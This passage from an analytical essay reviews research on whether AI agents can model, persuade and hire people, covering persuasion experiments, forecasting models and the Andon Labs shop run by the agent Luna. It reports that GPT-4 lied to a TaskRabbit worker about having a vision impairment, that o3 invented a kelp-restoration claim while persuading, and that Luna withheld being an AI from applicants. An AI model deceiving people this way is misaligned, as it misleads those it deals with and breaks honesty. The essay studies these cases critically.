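Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask questions, but far better than people when it didn't have to. Its predecessor, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern in the 2025 paper. People asked more questions and disclosed fewer facts than o3, which made more than twice as many disclosures as it needed. In one published game, o3 spent three messages praising proposal A for faster development and greater trust before it asked what the bot valued. The bot disliked both of these effects, and o3 had already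 told it about them.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people used a causal model of the bot, whereas o3 relied on associations. They also say the results do not establish the mechanism. o3 may have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it had learned. The bot's uncooperativeness may also have put o3 at a particular disadvantage, since language models learn from conversations in which people usually volunteer information. People were not very good at the game either. Some won every time, but others never did.

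The 65% in the revealed condition matters as much as the 6%. The games used many different combinations of values and missing facts, so o3 could not have learned by trial which disclosures would work on each target and had to infer this from what the target knew and wanted. Even if o3 only matched facts to preferences, as Moore and colleagues suggest, the dispatch program could not have done that.

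### Human targets

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. They played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the hidden condition, o3 now persuaded 51% of them and human persuaders 34%. With just over 40 games each, the difference is not statistically significant. o3 did this while asking less than one question every two games.

Moore and colleagues then checked what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. It would have taken the persuader's side in only 2% of the hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. The human targets generally chose as well as the bot or better. Their choices almost never scored lower than the bot's and scored higher 19% of the time. Some proposals suited both sides, and if one tied with the target's first choice, a person could agree to it where the bot would have kept its first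 choice. People also told the persuader what they wanted without being asked.

The third experiment let people act on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated with a survey. o3 reached 43% in the hidden condition and 94% in the revealed one. The 94% comes from only 18 games, because Moore and colleagues excluded any game in which the target's first choice did not fit the survey, which removed more than 70% of o3's games. When they restored the excluded games, o3's lead over people in the hidden condition became significant, while the difference between o3's results in the two conditions was no longer significant.

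When real values were at stake, a persuader could also try to change what the target cared about, or add attractive details. In one published conversation, o3 assured a target that 2% of a project's revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. The game specified only what each proposal would raise or lower, so o3 apparently invented this detail.

Moore and colleagues' own checks give little support to their suggestion that o3 succeeded with people partly by flooding the conversation with information. The number of different facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with human targets, and in the role-playing experiment, longer messages were associated with less success. The experiments do show that a persuader can often win people over without first finding out what they know or want, so a high success rate in larger persuasion experiments is not, by itself, evidence of a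 planning theory of mind.

### Newer models that plan around beliefs

o3 is no longer a current model. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested several newer ones, including GPT-5, on a task that turns the Sally story around. The model receives a set of beliefs to bring about and has to produce them by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Liam believe wrongly that a file is in the cabinet, for example, it can let him see the file there, send him out, and then move the file.

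GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. For 102 of the 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 got at least one question wrong about a matching story, but it succeeded on 74 of those 102 when it had to act. Question-based tests can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate what a model can do.

GPT-5's success varied more across settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception, than people's did. Slater and colleagues think that models may rely more on associations between words than on a single general ability. The task is also easier than dealing with people because the characters go wherever the model sends them and have no wishes of their own, so the model has nothing to ask them. GPT-5's result is therefore closer to o3's success in the revealed condition than to success in the hidden one.

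### Predicting behaviour in new experiments

The evidence is more favourable to models on the separate question of whether they can predict people in settings the models have not seen. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a language model called Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They trained it to predict what each participant chose next.

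Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices made by participants who were not in its training data (converted from the average score that Binz and colleagues report). The figure was about 56% for Llama without the extra training and about 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur had trained on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it also predicted choices better than both alternatives in a version about magic carpets. It improved on Llama even for logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, although its predictions there were much less certain.

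Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This matters for psychology, but less for premise 3, because an agent seeking a favour needs to predict the answer, whether or not it does so the way a human mind would. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a related doubt that affects the premise more directly. Centaur's results may partly reflect what it learned about the particular datasets, and such knowledge would not transfer. The experiments are also alike in that participants mostly choose among a few options set by the experimenter, and none involves a decision like whether to lend a stranger a van.

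Other researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents or to forecast the results of social experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on individual responses from 210 such experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the untuned model's. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. It also reports weaknesses in forecasts of field experiments on gender, ethnicity and social norms.

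As its title states, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) denies that realistic answers show a model can predict the effect of an intervention. For example, simulated respondents might give the right mix of answers to a question about taxes but react in the wrong way when a researcher shows them an argument for higher taxes. An agent trying to influence people needs to predict that reaction correctly.

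Vivalt (2026) tests that in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She gave language models the plans of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of the outcome among people. Using the average effect found in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

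Many of these interventions had small effects, so a forecast of no effect did fairly well. Astra's average squared error was still 47% lower than that forecast's, without web search, which is good evidence of transfer. However, the models had a detailed plan for each study, and they forecast the average response of groups of people. Such a forecast could help an agent choose between two letters to ten thousand customers, but it would help less in deciding what to say to one friend whose piano the movers dropped.

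### How knowledge of behaviour gives power

A system that can predict what people do can choose its actions accordingly. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that the danger depends on exactly what the system knows. They describe a person with three quantities. The *reward* R is what the person values, the *planner* p is how the person pursues it, more or less rationally, and the *policy* π is the resulting behaviour.

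R and p together determine π, but different pairs of R and p can produce the same π. Suppose Ana stays up until two every night watching a series with cliff-hangers. She may love it, or she may wish she could stop. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so watching her can't show which is true without some further assumption about what people value. Gorman and Armstrong say that the pair (R, p) contains strictly more information than π.

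Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system that knows π can predict how people will react to its actions, which gives it power over them whatever its goals are. Knowing R or p helps it work out π, so knowing people's values also gives it some of this power. But a system that knows only people's values has to offer them something they want in exchange for what it wants, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can get its way without giving them anything of value. They conclude that it is safer for an algorithm to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and deduce their values from behaviour.

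They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has ten matching numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between video and user on the preference features and Δ_p the distance on the irrationality features, the user finishes the video with probability

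e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

A recommender given all ten numbers gets users to finish about 77% of its videos. One that starts with no information begins below 40% and improves as it collects data on what users do. Recommenders given only the preferences or only the irrationalities fall in between, and do equally well because the formula treats the two alike. Gorman and Armstrong also include an aligned recommender, which always picks the video the user would most enjoy. Users finish only about 46% of its videos.

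The recommenders rank differently by how much they benefit users. Gorman and Armstrong set this benefit at 10 − 100Δ_R² per video watched, where zero is the value of doing something else. The aligned recommender gives users about +3, and the fully informed one about −2.4. Of the unaligned recommenders, the one that knows only preferences does the least harm at first, but it becomes more harmful as it learns users' irrationalities. The one that knows only irrationalities at first exploits them as much as it can, then becomes less harmful as it learns what users like.

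The simulation clarifies the argument but does not test it on people. Its formula assumes that users can be tricked into clicking, and it separates tricks from tastes, which real data would not label. Whether users lose overall also depends on the constant 10. If it were 14, the fully informed recommender would leave users slightly better off than if they had done something else, though still worse off than the aligned recommender would.

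The ignorant recommender gradually approaches the informed one because it serves the same user every day. Prior knowledge is therefore most useful at the start, and a founder choosing a business partner does not get daily repetition to learn from. The informed recommender has no language and no concept of a person. A narrow system like this could still, in principle, hold very accurate knowledge of how people respond to its few actions, so accuracy does not distinguish a language model from a narrow system.

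### What premise 3 may claim

The forecasting results support the claim in premise 3 that language models acquire models of people "broadly". Unlike a feed ranker, a single language model can predict reactions to a tax letter, a school programme or a cash grant without having tried any of them. o3's success in the revealed condition and GPT-5's success with rooms and objects also support the claim that language models can choose what to do using information they are given about someone's beliefs and, in o3's case, values.

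The evidence does not show that language-model agents understand minds as people do, or that they reliably find out what a particular person knows and wants before acting. o3 failed to do the latter against the bot, and the tests of newer models don't cover it. The agents' knowledge may be largely associative. But a model of people, as defined for the parcel example, only has to predict how people will respond to actions not yet tried, and sufficiently broad associations can do that.

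Premise 3 can therefore include broad, transferable knowledge of how people usually respond and some ability to reason from a person's stated beliefs and wants. This is enough for premise 2 in ordinary cases, where the other person responds as most people would or explains what they want. It is less likely to be enough when that person is unusual, guarded or opposed to the plan. An agent writing to the friend about the parcel can probably draft a request that most people would accept, but it may not ask about the move first.

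## What makes language models persuasive

Suppose an agent wants Ana's neighbour to sign a petition for a pedestrian crossing. It may know something about the neighbour, for example that her son walks to school. It may know how people in general respond to requests, for example that they are more likely to do something once they have said when they will do it. Or it may know about crossings, including how many accidents the road has had and what the council would pay. Knowledge of the neighbour and of people in general, but not of crossings, belongs to the model of people that a deliberate persuader needs according to premise 2. In several large experiments, much of language models' success at persuasion seems to come from how much they can say about the subject.

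### Language models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a human for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a model or a human. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade with facts and evidence.

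The human experts were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, and earned £140 an hour.

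| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points above the control group | Extra shift the models produced |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that any individual person was more persuasive than the models' average. They estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments, and no more of them appeared to beat that average than would be expected by chance.

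### What the models lost at human speed

The models had an obvious advantage in speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The platform also kept human persuaders from using prepared paragraphs by blocking pasting and stopping them from typing until their partner had replied.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers also limited some of the models to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds.

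The coached debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, and the full-speed models shifted them by 4.1 points more. The slowed models did only as well as the debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants were randomly assigned to the slowed models, so the limits on speed and length must have caused the loss of about 4 points.

The slowed models kept about 70% of the full effect. A model limited to writing at human speed and length could match champions who had had about 16 hours of paid preparation, but its lead over them depended on writing more and faster.

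### Why the number of claims does not settle the cause

Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead comes from how much information a model can deliver. They used an automated procedure to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Slowing the models cut this number from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned also fell, by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation.

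Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with models, the average number of claims correlated closely with the average shift in opinion (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The fit was looser, at 0.75, when only accurate claims were counted. Human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

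A correlation across 13 groups can't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because the groups differ in many other ways. A champion debater makes more claims than a crowd worker, but also prepares longer, argues better and can win more money. Slowing the models was an experimental test, but it changed message length, speed and number of claims at once. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may also give people less chance to think of objections.

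One comparison in the second experiment fits the explanation badly. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, or 54% more, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed models made about 12 claims but were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Either the debaters' individual claims were more persuasive, or the debaters persuaded people partly by some other means.

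Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to isolating the role of facts by removing parts of the conversation one at a time. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against it, and their belief fell by an average of 10.9 points out of 100. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. These conversations contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

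A further version told the model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote half as many words and made 17.7 claims of any kind instead of 26.2, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, so there was no sign of a loss. This does not quite contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. In their data, the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 37 to 12 cost 4.2 points. At the same rate, going from 26.2 to 17.7 would cost

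4.2 × ln(26.2/17.7) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points.

The 95% interval for the brief version runs from 1.5 points less than the full version to 6.9 points more, so a loss of that size is only just compatible with the result. There is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of persuasion needs some relevant facts than that more facts are always better. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it.

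If the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons: each claim may add a little, a long list may simply make a case look strong, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument to which a particular person is most receptive. In the last case, making many claims compensates for not knowing the listener. An agent that has no idea what Ana's neighbour cares about can bring up the accidents, the cost, the school run, wheelchairs and house prices in one message, whereas someone who has time for only four claims has to choose. Bringing up everything can weaken the persuader's case when some facts count against it, as they did in the MindGames experiments.

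### What a profile of the listener adds

Many people expected language models to persuade by tailoring their arguments to personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this in three earlier experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tried three methods:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the participant had written down for it, to the model's instructions.
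- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information and with nine further details, such as age, gender and party.
- They used the same information to choose among several replies that a model had drafted.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

Some studies report a larger benefit. The best known is probably *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent came to agree with it more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without the information, they were 22% higher, which could have been chance. The article originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information, but Salvi,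 Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal information raises the odds by 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128%, so the benefit could be large or absent.

The evidence from donation appeals is similarly mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans short posts for six charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first of two experiments, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, although posts tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%.

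Both experiments used the same posts written by a language model, so better tailoring by the model cannot explain the difference. The human writers were different, and those in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves. Length may also matter. A post of 280 characters has room for one or two appeals, so a wrong guess about the reader probably makes it less persuasive than the same mistake would make a long conversation.

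The literature does not settle whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had used personalisation. Two later summaries of the research, in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), cite some studies that favour tailored messages and others that find little advantage over a strong generic message.

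Even without a profile, a model reads what the other person writes and can answer it. The small effect of a profile, 0.43 points, is therefore what it adds to a conversation in which that person is already explaining their views. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed 200-word message, though a conversation is also longer. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, a single message written in reply to the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. These results may mean that answering someone's reasons matters a good deal, and that a profile adds little once the person has given them.

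### Instructions and training for persuasion

How people instruct a model matters more than what they tell it about the listener. In the 2025 experiments, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6, which is 27% more. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two techniques that did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening without judgement. Both depend on understanding the listener, so their poor results are more evidence that the models' persuasiveness came from something else, though the models may also have carried them out poorly.

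Using facts does not always make a model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction with American participants and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but with GPT-4.1 the share of people won over fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points above the control group. With either instruction, the models were more persuasive on average than a campaign video of a human advocate.

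Training for persuasion can make models even more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations in which they had measured the change in opinion, and trained a second model to predict that change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This method increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points for openly available models. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. For the leading commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

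Like a feed ranker, the second model relies on a learned way of influencing people, but it chooses among replies that a language model has just written for this listener and topic. The small Llama already shifted opinions by about 6 points before this training, so the training strengthened an existing ability.

### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion and getting someone to act seem to require different things. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on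 signing (a correlation of 0.05).

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. The gain in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while the change in opinion came mainly from those who didn't. If Ana's neighbour already wants the crossing, asking whether she could sign before dinner may do more to get her signature than giving her more accident statistics.

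The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether models also beat professionals at raising money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

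The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, so facts about the act of giving also contributed to this result. But in participants' ratings, the model's largest lead over the canvassers was for helping them plan how to give. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

### Which knowledge premise 2 requires

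If premise 2 requires a detailed model of the individual, the persuasion experiments are evidence against it. Models that began with no information about their listeners were more persuasive than champion debaters, and giving the models a profile of the listener made them only very slightly more persuasive. In MindGames, the o3 model also persuaded people while rarely asking what they wanted.

Besides knowing the subject, a persuader has to offer facts that the listener will count as reasons. A list of true statements about asphalt would not get the petition signed. The results on accuracy suggest that models have some grasp of what people will accept as a reason, which is part of a general knowledge of people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner had made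 things up. In the 2025 experiments, instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive but lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

There is also evidence that much of the models' persuasiveness comes from real knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, and when they told a model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. To separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of what people find convincing, an experiment would have to hold the number of claims fixed and vary whether they address the listener's reasons. Costello and colleagues propose similar work.

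A feed ranker has neither kind of knowledge in a form it could use here. Even if engineers logged signatures and the ranker learned which posts lead to them, it could not answer a neighbour who says that the last crossing caused traffic jams. So a modest form of Premise 2 holds for persuasion. To persuade a new person on a new topic, a persuader needs a broad sense of what people treat as a reason and something relevant to say. It can often learn the rest from the conversation.

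### How long the effect lasts and who would listen

Most of the change in political opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

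The effect may fade less for beliefs in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues report that in their original experiments the reduction in belief persisted for two months with little change. Fading hardly matters for an agent trying to get a signature today, but it matters much more for one that needs lasting support.

Getting people's attention is probably a tighter limit. The people in these experiments had signed up for paid surveys, and they stayed in conversations that few would begin unpaid. Across the first two experiments in the 2026 study, the models shifted opinions by an average of 13.9 points. If only one person in fifty agreed to such a conversation, the average shift among everyone approached would be under 0.3 points. A feed ranker, by contrast, already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see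 them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

An agent also has to get past the checks that platforms use to verify accounts before it can reach people. The people it reaches may be warier than study participants who did not know whether they were talking to a machine. According to the full title of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduces persuasion. Costello and colleagues found no clear drop in persuasion when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, though their experiment could detect only a large drop. The human persuaders in all these comparisons were strangers too, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of them.

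An agent can sometimes reach its goal by persuading only a few people. To get the crossing built, it may have to convince only the council officer who decides on road works. The experiments provide little evidence about persuading such an officer, who has heard most of the arguments before, must follow rules and has no reason to spend 15 minutes on a stranger's messages.

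## Getting people and organisations to do the work

After persuading the council officer, an agent without a body must still get a person to paint the crossing. Handing over a task this way takes six steps, each of which requires different knowledge.

### What a hirer has to know

| Step | What the hirer has to know | What else the hirer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a person could do the task | Which parts of the job need hands, a vehicle or a licence, and who does such work | Nothing |
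| Finding someone | Where such people advertise, and how to tell a good one from a bad one | A phone, or an account on a hiring website |
| Making an acceptable offer | What the person could earn elsewhere, and what would put them off | Money, and enough trust for the person to believe the offer |
| Instructing | What the person already knows, and which decisions they will need permission to make | A way to reach them while they work |
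| Checking | What good work looks like, and which evidence a careless worker could fake | A camera, a visit or a witness |
| Paying | What the two sides agreed | A means of payment that the worker accepts |

Economists study much of this as the principal-agent problem. The principal wants work done, and the agent who does it knows things that the principal doesn't. When the principal is an AI agent, "hirer" and "worker" are clearer names.

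Some of what the hirer doesn't know is hidden information, meaning facts the worker knows before the two sides agree. Suppose an AI agent wants a shop's walls painted. Skilled painters will not take the job for less than $900, while careless ones will take it for $500. If the AI cannot tell them apart and offers $700, only careless painters will accept. To hire a skilled painter, it has to pay $900 and also find a way to identify the skilled ones, for example by phoning their past customers.

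The other difficulty is hidden effort, which is how hard the worker tries once hired. Suppose careful work costs the painter $60 more in time than hasty work. The paint lasts a year with a probability of 90% after careful work and 50% after hasty work. If the hirer cannot watch, it can promise a bonus *b* that the painter receives only if the paint lasts. Taking care is worthwhile for the painter when

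0.9*b* − 60 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means *b* ≥ 150.

A careful painter then earns an average bonus of 0.9 × $150 = $135. A hirer who could watch the work would need to pay only $60 extra for care, so being unable to watch costs the hirer up to $75. The cost is lower if the painter accepts a lower basic fee in return for the bonus.

To choose the bonus this way, the hirer needs a rough idea of how painters work and why paint peels. The painter also has to believe the money will arrive a year later, which depends on the hirer's standing.

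A system with the necessary knowledge and access may still fail to take an available step, or may take one that most people who hire others would reject as dishonest. Real cases of delegation differ in which steps the system will take, as well as in its knowledge and access.

### Hiring strangers online

The best-known early case, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), covers only part of the sequence. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

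The test shows that a 2023 model could come up with a false excuse that a stranger would accept, and that it would use it. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have done the whole job alone, because a human experimenter carried out its actions on the website.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lists people who offer to do physical tasks for agents. Early press coverage described far more people offering to work than agents offering jobs. The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how well agents delegate, because a sign-up shows only that someone is willing to be hired. A finished job is much better evidence, since the hirer has to describe the task, agree a price, check the result and pay. Even then, a person may have chosen the task and used an agent only to post it.

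### How Luna staffed a shop

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents on real tasks, ran a fuller test in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna a $100,000 budget, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna also had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026, selling books, candles, games and art prints.

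Andon Labs says Luna recognised that it would need people to paint the walls and prevent theft. This did not require unusual insight, since almost any description of a shop mentions its staff. But Luna had no ready-made command for hiring, and it had to work out for itself which jobs to fill. It used gig workers to build the shop and full-time employees to run it. It found painters on Yelp, a business listings website, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished.

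Luna made at least one bad mistake when looking for workers. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna picked a painter based in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, apparently because of a location menu on Yelp. The language model behind Luna surely had the information that a painter in Afghanistan could not paint a wall in San Francisco the following week, but Luna failed to apply it while filling in a form.

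Luna advertised for permanent staff on the jobs site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It made some offers after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no experience in retail. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and that an agent in an Andon Labs café used the same process to hire a barista.

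Asking for retail experience is a sensible response to hidden information, because someone who has held such a job has shown some ability to do it. A short phone call reveals much less, since an applicant can sound friendly and competent but often turn up late for work.

### Why Luna did not advertise itself as an AI

The applicants also lacked information about who was hiring them. Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when asked. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones before they had read about the role. According to SFist (2026), Luna began its interviews with the two people it hired without telling them that an AI would be their only boss. One of them, Felix Johnson, told NBC Bay Area that when he asked during the hiring process whether he would ever speak to a human,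 Luna said no.

In its explanation, Luna predicted how people would respond to a listing it had not tried, which requires a model of people rather than an action learned from past results. The explanation is weaker evidence of why Luna did not mention the AI, since a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in what it did. Nobody tested the prediction by posting a second listing that mentioned the AI, which might have made the job more interesting to some good applicants.

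In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 lied when asked directly whether it was a robot, whereas Luna answered truthfully when Johnson asked. But Luna had not disclosed that it was an AI before then, so applicants spent time applying before learning something that many of them would have wanted to know first.

### Missing staff and missing permissions

Luna was worse at managing its workers than at recruiting them. SFist reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute. The Next Web reports that the problem came the next day, when Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask for help. In both accounts, Luna was able to ask employees for help but had failed to keep track of who was due to work.

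Another failure came from giving a worker too little authority. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston, visited in June and tried to buy two mugs. Customers ordered by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

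A human manager would normally tell staff what to do when the manager is away. This advice is common in writing about management, so the model had probably encountered it. To do the same, Luna would have had to anticipate its own absence and notice that its worker could not sell anything without it.

Workers can also correct a hirer's mistakes. At the café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. The staff's knowledge saved Mona from a worse mistake, whereas the principal-agent problem usually treats what the worker knows as a difficulty for the hirer. An agent that hires sensible people and listens to them can manage with less knowledge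 of its own.

### What Andon Labs supplied

Andon Labs paid for the experiment and also did some of the work. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, told Business Insider that people at the company had helped with signing the lease and with legal matters such as permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Luna could choose employees but had no legal capacity to sign their contracts. The company formally employs everyone who works in the shop, guarantees their pay and says it will step in when necessary.

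This arrangement made Luna's offers easier to accept, because a worker who doubted that an AI would pay could rely on a company that had promised to do so. Luna also did not have to earn the wages from sales. Johnson told a reporter that the shop's backers would cover its rent and operations for three years, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). By August, the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. An agent with only its own money and reputation would have found it much harder to attract workers.

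Luna had discretion within these limits. A post in its voice, *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. When Luna lacked a tool or was unsure about strategy, it asked a group of humans it called the Board. Melissa Ayr, a local artist, dealt directly with Luna over which of her works the shop would display and on what terms. This was also a sort of delegation, since Ayr supplied the goods and Luna's shop sold them.

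Much of this account comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from attention to its experiments. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose except to market the company. The leases, the employees and the unsold stock are real, but outsiders have a harder time judging how often people at Andon Labs guided Luna's choices. The company's own description of the August dismissal shows that such guidance could matter a great deal.

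### The August dismissal

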